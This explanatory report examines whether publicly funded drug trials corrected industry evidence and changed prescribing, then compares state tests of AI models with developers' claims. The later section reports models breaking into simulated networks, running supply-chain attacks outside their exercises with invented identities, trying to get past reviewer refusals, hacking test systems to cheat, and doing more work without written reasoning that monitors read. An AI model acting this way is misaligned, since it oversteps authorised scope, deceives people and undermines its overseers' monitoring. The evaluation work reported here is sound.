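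The network then tested whether patients with poor sight needed to start on the expensive drug. In a 2022 trial of 312 eyes, it assigned half to aflibercept and half to bevacizumab, switching eyes in the bevacizumab group to aflibercept if they did not improve enough. Average gains over two years were 15.0 letters with aflibercept and 14.0 with bevacizumab first, and the difference was not significant. But 70 percent of the eyes in the bevacizumab group switched. This trial supports starting with bevacizumab, though the earlier trial remains good evidence that many of these patients will need a stronger drug.

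### How often new treatments win

Like ALLHAT and CATIE, these trials are not a random sample. To find out what usually happens, researchers have to count every trial in a series, including the unremarkable and unpublished ones. *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) does this for four series of publicly funded trials, totalling 743 trials and 297,744 patients.

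Slightly more than half of the trials favoured the new treatment. On average, new treatments reduced the risk of a bad primary outcome by about 9 percent (pooled ratio 0.91, 99 percent confidence interval 0.88 to 0.95). Few were much better than the old ones, and the success rate had not changed in half a century. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that an ethical system should produce this pattern, because doctors should randomly assign patients only when they are unsure which treatment is better. New treatments should therefore lose about as often as they win.

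It is therefore easy to collect examples on either side. If 45 percent of the 743 trials favoured the established treatment, about 330 trials would support the argument that new treatments are overrated, and slightly more would support the opposite argument.

Public trials that find no significant difference between an old drug and a new one are even more common. *Treatment Success in Cancer* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) examined 84 comparisons from a publicly funded Canadian trials group. Only 26 found a statistically significant difference, with 21 favouring the new treatment and five the old.

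Dent and Raftery (2011), in *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, sorted British publicly funded trials by comparing each confidence interval with the difference the investigators had hoped to detect. A tie is a "true negative" if the interval excludes that difference; otherwise, the trial may have been too small. By this standard, CUtLASS 1 was a true negative.

Comparing the results of public trials with those of company trials is the better test of whether public trials correct industry. An earlier analysis by Djulbegovic's group found that new treatments came out ahead in 56 percent of published trials with government or non-profit funding and 74 percent of those with company funding. Established treatments therefore won 44 percent of the public trials and 26 percent of the company trials. Even if company bias explained the whole gap, it would account for only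 18 of every 44 public trials that favoured the established treatment, because the other 26 would be expected even at the rate found in company trials.

Bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since companies and governments test different things. The 2013 study also covered 50 cancer comparisons by GlaxoSmithKline, including unpublished ones, which the company had to disclose after a lawsuit by New York State. The company's investigators judged the new treatment superior in 80 percent of them, compared with 44 percent for the Canadian group. But three-quarters of the company's comparisons were of drugs for nausea, and for those drugs the average effects were nearly the same in both groups. All 11 of the company's comparisons with placebo or no treatment were significant, which suggests that it often chose questions with predictable answers. The overall difference between the groups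 also faded over time, and one company and one public group are a narrow basis for any general claim.

A success rate of just over half is a reasonable starting point for judging a public trial of a marketed drug, but the true rate for such drugs could be higher or lower. Most of the 743 trials were in cancer, and many tested experimental treatments that doctors had not yet widely adopted, unlike the heavily promoted drugs in ALLHAT and CATIE. The review also included only trials designed to show superiority, so CATT, IVAN and RACAT would not have qualified.

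A win or tie for the old drug in a public trial therefore counts as a correction of industry only if company evidence had favored the newer drug on the same comparison and the public trial was large enough to detect the advantage the company claimed. CUtLASS 1 comes closest to meeting both conditions, while CATIE meets the first but only partly meets the second. RACAT filled a gap in the evidence. The Hospitalist's *Lessons Learned From the RACAT Trial* says that no blinded trial had addressed RACAT's question before, partly because drug companies gave it low priority. CATT likewise supplied a comparison that Genentech had little reason to make.

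## What doctors prescribed after the trials

A public trial can correct the published evidence about a drug without changing what patients take. Pharmacy records and insurance claims show that doctors prescribed the cheap older drugs only a little more after the ALLHAT and CATIE results were published. The larger changes were drops in prescriptions for alpha-blockers, which ALLHAT had linked to heart failure, and olanzapine, which CATIE had linked to weight gain.

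### What prescribing records can attribute to a trial

The simplest way to measure a trial's effect on prescribing is to compare a drug's share of prescriptions before and after the trial's publication, but this misleads when the share was already changing. Suppose a drug's share falls by one percentage point a year, from 10 percent to 3 percent over eight years. It averages 8.5 percent in the first four years and 4.5 percent in the last four. A trial published in the middle would seem to have cut use almost in half, even though the share fell at the same rate throughout.

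In an interrupted time series, researchers take many measurements before and after an event and test whether the level jumped or the slope changed. Fretheim, Håvelsrud and colleagues (2007) used this method on Norwegian prescriptions in *The Effects of Mandatory Prescribing of Thiazides for Newly Treated, Uncomplicated Hypertension*. They warn that researchers can make an effect look bigger or smaller by choosing which months to treat as a transition period, and say that researchers should therefore publish their plan beforehand.

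Neither method can separate a trial's effect on prescribing from the effects of other events at about the same time. For example, the US guideline JNC 7 came out within months of the main ALLHAT paper. A comparison group of doctors who had never heard of the trial would help, but is hard to find for a famous trial. Claims data also rarely show why a doctor chose a drug.

### Doxazosin and Pfizer's response

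US prescriptions for alpha-blockers rose steadily from 1996 to 1999. In January 2000 NHLBI stopped the doxazosin arm of ALLHAT, mainly because of heart failure, and the trend reversed. Between 1999 and 2002 new pharmacy orders fell by 26 percent, from 5.15 million to 3.79 million a year. Use reported by a sample of office-based doctors fell by 54 percent. Alpha-blockers also relieve the symptoms of an enlarged prostate, which ALLHAT did not study, so the pharmacy figures may understate how much doctors reduced their use for blood pressure.

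The fall in alpha-blocker prescriptions is the best evidence that ALLHAT changed practice, because prescriptions had been rising and began to fall around the time of the trial's findings. Changes in price, generic versions and competing drugs did not seem to explain much of the fall, although companies had stopped promoting alpha-blockers, which may have hastened it. *Doctors substantially reduced their prescribing of alpha-blockers for hypertension*, a summary by the US health research agency AHRQ, calls the fall substantial, but pharmacies still dispensed 13.4 million alpha-blocker prescriptions in 2002.

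Pfizer sold doxazosin as Cardura, which had worldwide sales of about $800 million. The company told reporters it had taken no action after the trial because the FDA had not required any, News On 6 reported. Its spokeswoman said Pfizer believed Cardura "does not cause congestive heart failure and that the label is appropriate". By then, the American College of Cardiology had advised doctors to stop prescribing the drug for high blood pressure or to reassess its use.

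Lawyers for patients took Pfizer to court, and the judge told them to go to the FDA. In January 2001 they filed a citizen's petition, formally asking the agency to make Pfizer notify every US patient who had taken Cardura for blood pressure, and to put a boxed warning about the ALLHAT results on the label. An FDA advisory committee heard the case that May.

In *Testimony on Petition to Relabel Doxazosin (Cardura)*, Wolfe and Sasich, speaking for the consumer group Public Citizen, said that documents in the petition showed Pfizer scripting evasive answers to questions about ALLHAT, with different versions for different kinds of doctor. Sales representatives were not raising the trial themselves. Wolfe and Sasich wanted pharmacists to give patients a leaflet about the results with every prescription.

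This account comes from Pfizer's opponents, and the company had a point about causation, which ALLHAT could not settle without a placebo group. But whatever the cause, a doctor choosing a first drug needed to know that heart failure was about half as common on chlorthalidone. Chlorthalidone also cost less, at $9.49 a month against $44.59 for Cardura at one Washington pharmacy.

The committee said it needed more ALLHAT data before recommending any change to the label, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Pfizer Cardura*. Doctors had begun to abandon alpha-blockers without a new warning from the FDA. It is hard to know how much a warning would have added. Wolfe and Sasich cited the stomach drug cisapride. At one site, 60 percent of the patients prescribed it had a known reason not to take it, and 58 percent still did after a letter to doctors and a stronger label. But they also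 cited the antihistamine terfenadine, for which dangerous combinations with two other drugs fell by 80 percent.

Pfizer (2003) continued to dispute the criticism, writing to the television programme Frontline that the claims put to it oversimplified the difficulties of treating high blood pressure. Pink Sheet reports that the company later combined an after-the-fact analysis of ALLHAT data with its own trial, ASCOT, to argue that the label for its drug amlodipine should describe it as non-inferior to diuretics. But ALLHAT had set no non-inferiority margin, and ASCOT had compared amlodipine with a beta-blocker.

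### Why diuretics gained so little

After ALLHAT and JNC 7, the number of patients starting treatment on a thiazide-type diuretic rose by 5 to 10 percent, according to studies cited in *Antihypertensive Medication Classes Used among Medicare Beneficiaries Initiating Treatment in 2007–2010* (Kent, Shimbo and colleagues, 2014), but most patients still started on other drugs.

Kent and colleagues then examined 32,142 people aged 65 or over who had filled no blood pressure prescription for a year. In 2007, 19.2 percent of them started on a thiazide-type diuretic, alone or with another drug. By 2010, 17.9 percent did, while 31.3 percent started on an ACE inhibitor. Doctors followed the guideline somewhat more than these figures suggest, because about half the patients had diabetes, heart disease or another condition for which it could recommend a different drug. Black patients were 48 percent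 more likely than white patients to start on a thiazide. That fits ALLHAT's findings, but doctors already had a reason from earlier research to prefer diuretics for Black patients.

Curt Furberg, the first chair of ALLHAT's steering committee, blamed the drug industry, which he said "ganged up and attacked" the trial, according to a KFF Health News summary of his remarks. John Flack, a medical professor who had consulted for drug companies, thought ALLHAT's question had become outdated.

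Changes in price and evidence are another possible explanation. ACE inhibitors and calcium channel blockers became cheaper as generic versions appeared, so choosing a diuretic saved less money. Later trials and a pooled analysis suggested that the main drug classes differed little, and not all other guidelines put diuretics first. By 2010 a doctor could reasonably start a patient on a generic ACE inhibitor.

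Falling prices explain the decline after 2007 better than the small rise before it. In the mid-2000s the veterans' hospital in Houston paid $0.63 for 90 days of the diuretic hydrochlorothiazide and $63.54 for 90 days of amlodipine, according to *A quasi-experimental test of an intervention* (Ashton, Khan and colleagues, 2007). Falling prices can't explain why doctors still chose amlodipine while the gap was that wide.

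The government tried to promote the ALLHAT result. *Forces marshalled to spread word of hypertension study* (Landers, 2004) reports that the National Institutes of Health paid for the trial's investigators to visit other doctors, as drug company representatives do. In 2006 NHLBI announced a three-year campaign costing $3.7 million, less than 3 percent of the trial's reported cost of $130 million.

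### Antipsychotics after CATIE

In *The Impact of the Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness (CATIE)*, Berkowitz, Patel and colleagues (2012) looked for CATIE's effect in claims for 18,757 people with schizophrenia on Missouri Medicaid, the state's public insurance for people on low incomes. They reasoned that prescriptions for both olanzapine and perphenazine should have risen if doctors had followed the trial.

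The share of patients who received perphenazine rose from 0.4 percent in the year before CATIE's main paper to 0.5 percent in the year after. That was 18 more people out of about 13,000 and could have been chance. Among psychiatrists' patients, the share rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, a statistically significant increase, while other doctors' prescribing of the drug barely changed. The CATIE paper on costs, published in December 2006, had no visible effect on perphenazine prescribing.

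The share of olanzapine, which patients in CATIE had stayed on longest, fell from 18.7 to 14.9 percent. The share of aripiprazole, a newer drug that CATIE had not tested, rose from 9.7 to 11.6 percent.

Doctors may have been responding to CATIE when they prescribed less olanzapine, because the trial had also confirmed that the drug caused the most weight gain. But lawsuits and press reports about diabetes appeared in the same period, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their influence from the trial's. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that doctors treating a lifelong illness worry more about long-term harm than about cost or short-term benefit. That would also explain the low use of perphenazine, since doctors associate older drugs with lasting movement disorders. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

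The response was somewhat larger in New York's state psychiatric hospitals. Among about 2,100 inpatients with schizophrenia, use of perphenazine rose from 1.2 percent in 2005 to 2.6 percent a year later, though comparing a low point with a high point exaggerates the change. Clozapine use rose from 20.6 to 24.9 percent over two years, and the increase became significant soon after CATIE reported, in April 2006, that clozapine worked best for patients whom other drugs had failed. There was no such rise in clozapine use in Missouri. Doctors in a state hospital system may have found it easier to act on the finding, but neither study had a comparison group.

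### A rule in Norway and a promise in Houston

In March 2004 Norway's national insurance stopped paying for drugs other than thiazides in newly treated, uncomplicated cases of high blood pressure, unless the doctor had a medical reason for not using a thiazide. The doctor had to note the reason in the patient's record. Officials did little checking and penalised nobody.

Fretheim and colleagues followed new patients at 61 general practices in and around Oslo. Thiazides made up about 10 percent of first prescriptions before the rule and about 25 percent afterwards. Thiazide use showed no upward trend during the baseline period, January to November 2003, which immediately followed the main ALLHAT paper. It rose in the three months around the rule's announcement and then stayed level. This sudden shift is much stronger evidence of the rule's effect than a simple difference between two years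 would be.

Blood pressure control did not detectably worsen, and patients were no more likely to need a second drug. Even so, doctors gave 75 percent of new patients a drug other than a thiazide, and Fretheim and colleagues doubted that medical reasons could explain so many exceptions. They estimated that the rule saved only about $720,000 in its first year, partly because other drugs were getting cheaper. Savings could reach $5.5 million a year after five years, as more patients started on thiazides.

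The researchers already favored thiazides. Some of them had published an estimate of what Norway could save by prescribing them first, and in an earlier trial they had promoted the drugs to about a third of these practices. With those practices excluded, however, the rise in thiazide prescribing was 17 percentage points instead of 15. The rule achieved this with much less effort than the earlier trial, which used visits, feedback and computer reminders and raised thiazide prescribing by 10 points at considerable cost.

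The case of the Houston veterans' hospital is less clear-cut. In August 2003, doctors in its teaching clinic heard that a senior official planned to return to hospitals any money they saved by using thiazides. The doctors discussed hiring another clinician with the money, but it never arrived. A statistical search for turning points found one clear shift in the clinic's thiazide prescribing, which occurred that same month, before the doctors had begun their project to promote the drugs.

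The doctors discussed putting ALLHAT into practice at the same meeting, so that attention alone may have changed what they prescribed, even without the promise. They had also banned drug company representatives from the clinic earlier that year.

The project ran for ten and a half months and used lectures, pocket cards and reminders in patients' charts. Thiazide use rose from 32.3 to 41.4 percent of eligible patients in the clinic, and from 24.8 to 30.6 percent in the hospital's other primary care clinics, which served as the comparison. The project took more than 2,000 hours of staff time, and the clinic's gain was about 3 percentage points larger than the comparison clinics'. That difference probably understates what such efforts can do, because the comparison clinics turned out to be running their own thiazide project.

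### The veterans' trial of injected risperidone

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) pays for trials, employs doctors and buys their patients' drugs, so it should be as well placed as any institution to turn a public trial's results into practice. In 2005 it began a trial comparing risperidone injections, given every two weeks, with whatever antipsychotic tablets the doctor preferred, in veterans with schizophrenia or a related disorder. The injection was the first long-acting form of a second-generation antipsychotic, and many hoped it would keep patients out of hospital by making sure they took their medicine.

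The results, published in March 2011, showed no significant reduction in hospital admissions and no difference in symptoms, quality of life or major side effects. According to the trial's protocol, such a result could justify discouraging use of the injection, which cost many times more than other antipsychotics. The VHA did not introduce a policy to discourage its use.

*Can multisite clinical trial results change clinical practice?* (Rosenheck, Anand and colleagues, 2023) then examined VHA records for about 115,000 patients. Rosenheck had also led the trial. The table shows the share of patients on any antipsychotic who started each injection in selected years. Paliperidone, which is closely related to risperidone and comes from the same manufacturer, is injected only every four weeks.

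| Year | Started injected risperidone (%) | Started injected paliperidone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2.3 | not available |
| 2009 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| 2010 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 2011 (trial published) | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2013 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 2015 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

New starts on injected risperidone were more than a third lower in the four years after publication than in the four years before. But the decline had begun before publication, and its slope did not change detectably afterwards (P = 0.70). With only nine yearly figures, the test could have missed a modest effect. Patients switched from risperidone to paliperidone more often from 2011, possibly in response to the trial.

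If this was a response to the trial, it did not save money. Paliperidone had not been shown to work better than risperidone, and a later public trial found no advantage over injected haloperidol. VHA spending on second-generation injections still rose from $12.9 million in 2007 to $30.2 million in 2015. Rosenheck and colleagues point to vigorous marketing and the convenience of fewer injections.

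The pattern was the same after a veterans' trial of risperidone for post-traumatic stress disorder also reported no benefit in 2011. Use had been falling by about 8.3 percent a year before the trial and fell by 7.4 percent a year afterwards.

### Testing the five explanations

Justin Timbie and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, offered a general explanation in *Five Reasons That Many Comparative Effectiveness Studies Fail to Change Patient Care* (2012), which draws on a RAND report's case studies of CATIE and four other studies. Adams (2012) lists the five reasons as financial incentives, ambiguous results, biases among medical professionals, a mismatch between research questions and the needs of those who use the research, and little use of tools that help people make decisions.

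The researchers interviewed 53 individuals or groups, 11 of them about CATIE. Most of the industry representatives they approached declined. Interviews are good for finding possible explanations, but people can easily find reasons for a disappointing result in hindsight. The prescribing records are a partly separate test, especially for ALLHAT, which was not one of the case studies.

Ambiguity fits the ALLHAT records well. Doctors dropped alpha-blockers after a clear excess of heart failure, but they changed much less after a tie on heart attacks and a disputed claim of superiority. Yet the injected risperidone trial had a fairly clear result and no detectable effect. A tie can also change practice quickly. In the table of trials in O’Reilly (2012), in *Comparative effectiveness research faces obstacles in changing how doctors practice*, doctors rapidly abandoned bone marrow transplants for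 metastatic breast cancer once a trial found no gain in survival. A transplant is gruelling, so patients had much more to gain from avoiding it than from changing one blood pressure pill for another. (The same table lists ALLHAT as having caused no change in practice, which overlooks the fall in alpha-blockers.)

RAND calls money the most fundamental influence. That is convincing for procedures such as coronary stenting, which doctors are paid to perform, but less so for pills, since a doctor usually earns the same fee whichever one they prescribe. Drug companies' incentives matter more here. The companies had a strong reason to promote aripiprazole and paliperidone, while nobody had a comparable reason to promote perphenazine. One person told RAND that sales representatives made a significant effort to counter CATIE's findings.

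Bias is the hardest explanation to test, because we can't tell from prescription records what doctors believed. Use of two new drugs rose without evidence that they were better, which would be consistent with doctors assuming that newer means better, but marketing could produce the same pattern. Some of the resistance also came from experience, because psychiatrists who had seen patients with severe tardive dyskinesia were understandably reluctant to return to older drugs.

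That concern also supports the idea that trials are designed to answer the wrong question. Many prescribers' main worry was how often perphenazine causes tardive dyskinesia over the long term, and CATIE could not settle that. Delay made the problem worse in the veterans' trial. Its results came out six years after it began, when doctors were already moving to a drug it had not tested.

The shortage of decision tools explains the least. Reminders and pocket cards in Houston brought a modest gain, while Norway more than doubled thiazide use without such tools. RAND describes a computer form that VHA doctors had to fill in before prescribing a second-generation antipsychotic. The form did not change practice, and after the drug industry noticed it, new VHA policies banned such requirements.

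Norway's experience suggests that it also matters whether the organisation paying for the drugs acts on the result, which the list of five does not emphasise. When CATIE began, 21 US states required prior approval for at least one second-generation antipsychotic. By June 2006, nine months after the trial's main results came out, only four more states required it. RAND found that states feared a backlash from patient groups, who argued that people with schizophrenia already had too little access to care. Several insurers and public payers did persuade doctors to try cheaper drugs first by showing them records of their own prescribing, but this often took years.

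## State tests of AI models beside the developers' own findings

A state test of an AI model, like a public drug trial, can correct only a claim that someone has already made. The test confirms a developer's finding if its result supports the same conclusion, qualifies the finding if it shows that the finding holds only under some conditions, and contradicts the finding if the two cannot both be right.

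GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful case because UK AISI tested it on several points that OpenAI also reported on. OpenAI usually compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The developer's findings in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which also has a section on UK AISI's results.

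| OpenAI's finding | UK AISI's finding | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability | Both broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run | Confirms |
| GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol | In simulations it attacked outside targets more often than earlier OpenAI models | Contradicts for this behaviour, qualifies the general claim |
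| GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning | It may be able to do much longer tasks without any written reasoning | Confirms |
| GPT-6 Astra showed no sign of a wider harmful plan in simulated coding work | It did not sabotage AI safety research unprompted | Confirms, on a narrow test |

### The "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level, and at the release it wrote that Astra had reached it.

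UK AISI tested the claim on Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute had left a weak route into its earlier simulated networks for models to find, but it left none in this one. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

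GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 attempts that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Much of the press coverage led with the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The medians were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The results mostly concern the second definition, and UK AISI concluded that they support OpenAI's rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect what the public versions would do. This was the right choice for checking the rating, because "Critical" describes what a model can do without safeguards. But the test doesn't show how likely it is that an OpenAI customer could use the model to break into a company's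 systems.

Zero Energy also had automated defences but no security staff to monitor it and respond. The test therefore does not show whether either model could avoid detection or do lasting damage on a live network. The simulated network was smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

The setup error is harder to dismiss. A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended. They had no login details, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that they in effect started like an attacker who already has a foothold. OpenAI's second definition requires an attack from start to finish, and this attack may have skipped part of the start. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

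Twelve successes in twelve attempts are statistically consistent with a true success rate as low as 74 percent on this network. A bigger limitation is that the tests used only one network. Repeated runs show how reliably a model beats Zero Energy, but they show little about how it would do on other networks, just as treating one patient twelve times would show little about a drug. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Whether the rating is exactly right therefore depends partly on how well defended a target must be to count as hardened. It is much less doubtful that these models are far better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, although UK AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts.

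### "Better aligned", with an exception

OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more often acts as its developer and users intend. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and an automated monitor flagged 34 serious problems with Astra and 73 with Sol. In another test, after an automated reviewer refused the model permission for an action, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 percent of cases and Astra in none. When a warning or an access restriction blocked the model, Sol looked for another route in 64 percent of cases and Astra in 19 percent.

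UK AISI tested for a more specific behavior, supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people will use. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, including the internet. In 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), the model went outside the exercise and took actions such as attacking open-source projects. It sometimes invented identities to deceive the projects' developers, or made honest contributions first to win their trust.

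When the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly, the count fell sharply, to 2 in 500. A company using the model could reasonably take some comfort from that, provided its staff write such rules.

On 28 September UK AISI also reported that Astra carried out this kind of attack more often than previous OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports the later rate, which is more than twice the rate in the system card. The rate evidently depends a good deal on the setup or on how the testers count, so neither number should be read as a fixed property of the model.

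For this one behaviour, the state test reversed OpenAI's ranking of its own models. It does not overturn OpenAI's general claim, because OpenAI drew on a much wider set of situations and UK AISI acknowledged that it had tested only "a small band of undesired behaviors". The system card's account of the supply-chain test gives Astra's rate but no rate for any earlier OpenAI model. Readers could therefore see on launch day that the problem existed, but could not see that it had got worse until the comparison came out 25 days later.

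The main objection to the test is that Astra may have recognized that the scenario was simulated. The model often raised this possibility in its written reasoning and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nobody can be hurt, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. UK AISI accepted this point and began further experiments.

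Earlier incidents give a good reason not to dismiss the result, however. Models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their instructions. One such failure happened at the institute itself, when AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. UK AISI later published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack.

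The same objection applies to OpenAI's favourable results. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned this, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This partly answers the objection, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

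The developer and the state agreed on two other points. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misconduct in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works and that automated monitors read. UK AISI's evaluations suggest that the length of task Astra can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold, which would leave monitors less to read. The institute also found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. This fits OpenAI's finding that none of the replayed tasks showed signs of a broader harmful plan, though both tests covered fairly specific kinds of misconduct.

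### Cheating and safeguards

In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating is evidence of how a model behaves, but it also makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model that breaks the rules of a test may pass without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6 Sol agree with the institute's. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and added a second, forbidden way to get the answer, which required breaking into the system that ran the test. It designed this test after earlier models had attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on similar problems. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the test system in 55.4 percent of attempts. Astra never attacked it. The July report came out before Astra's release, so it cannot confirm or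 contradict Astra's better result.

State and developer findings on safeguards are harder to match. OpenAI reports that in its tests Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In February 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated technique could produce universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's restrictions across many requests, against the best defended systems. That work came seven months before Astra, so it does not test OpenAI's figure. But it is a reason not to assume that a model with a high refusal rate will stop a determined attacker, who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

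OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its older models also has a weakness, similar to that of a drug trial that admits patients the older drug has already failed to help. For the system card's tests with fixed sets of trick prompts, OpenAI used prompts written to defeat its earlier models, and it acknowledges that low scores for those models are therefore to be expected. Half the prompts came from an attacking program that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. This guards against Astra having learned the answers, but it leaves the older models at a disadvantage.

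UK AISI has also tested the filtering of dangerous material from training data as a general safeguard. In October 2026 it examined filtered open-weight models of proteins, which anyone can download and modify. The filtering worked and was selective, but its effect did not necessarily last after further training. A developer's finding about such a model at launch could therefore be true but not apply to versions that people make later.

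### Two companies' models on the same tests

A developer can easily compare a new model with its own older ones, but buyers and governments often want to know how it compares with a rival's. UK AISI has published some comparisons between rival developers' models.

One of UK AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step simulated attack on a small company network with weak defences. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in a result published in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. The institute also tested models from both companies on shorter hacking tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on the expert-level tasks of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

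The tester compared named models from competing developers on the same tasks, and it sells none of them. But the order of the top two is uncertain because they were only 2.8 points apart. The full set had 95 tasks across four levels of difficulty. Even if all 95 had been at the expert level, the standard error of the difference between two models passing about 70 percent would be between 6 and 7 points, treating the results as independent. Both models attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this, but there were also fewer than 95 expert tasks. The top two models' leads over GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 are more believable.

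The results for the long simulated attack are noisier still. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version of the same model in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts in the earlier account and 3 of 10 in the later one. However, the later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A result for "Mythos Preview" could therefore depend on which version the testers had.

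Zero Energy may eventually provide a better comparison between companies. UK AISI has so far published results on it only for OpenAI's models, but expects to test other developers' models as well.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The closest equivalent to a head-to-head drug trial is an evaluation that CAISI, a US government body, published in autumn 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks, and the DeepSeek models trailed on almost all of them. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that they were also more vulnerable to hacking than some of their American rivals.

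CAISI has since repeated the exercise with newer models. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American ones. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability.

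For its DeepSeek V4 evaluation, CAISI used 16 benchmarks to put 35 models on one scale, much as examiners compare students who have sat papers of different difficulty. A 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a given task. If one model solves a task 50 percent of the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 200 points lower solves it 25 percent of the time (1 to 3), and a model 400 points lower solves it 10 percent of the time (1 to 9). Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* that DeepSeek V4 stood about where the best American models had been eight months earlier.

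The overall gap depends on which benchmarks go into the single scale, so a buyer who needs a model for one purpose should look at the separate results. Digital Watch reports that V4 did best in mathematics, software engineering and the natural sciences.

An obvious objection to CAISI's tests of Chinese models is that the United States has an interest in the result. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, calls it a key element in efforts "to secure and advance American leadership in AI". President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. When the first DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and described reliance on the Chinese models as "dangerous and shortsighted", in a statement quoted by MeriTalk. If a drug company introduced a trial of a competitor's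 product in those terms, readers would have reason to doubt the trial.

A tester with an interest in the result can still be right. NHLBI had an interest in ALLHAT's result, and the trial's finding on heart attacks has held up. CAISI's defenders can point out that it named the models and that DeepSeek's are open to download, so a sceptic can run the public benchmarks again. That is a stronger safeguard than most drug trials offer, since an individual sceptic cannot repeat a trial like ALLHAT. CAISI's researchers also cautioned that their first findings were preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

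The best reply comes from UK AISI, which separately measured how far leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Britain is an American ally, so UK AISI isn't neutral, but like CAISI it found a lag. The lag it found is somewhat smaller than CAISI's eight months, perhaps because CAISI's figure covers five fields and UK AISI's covers only one.

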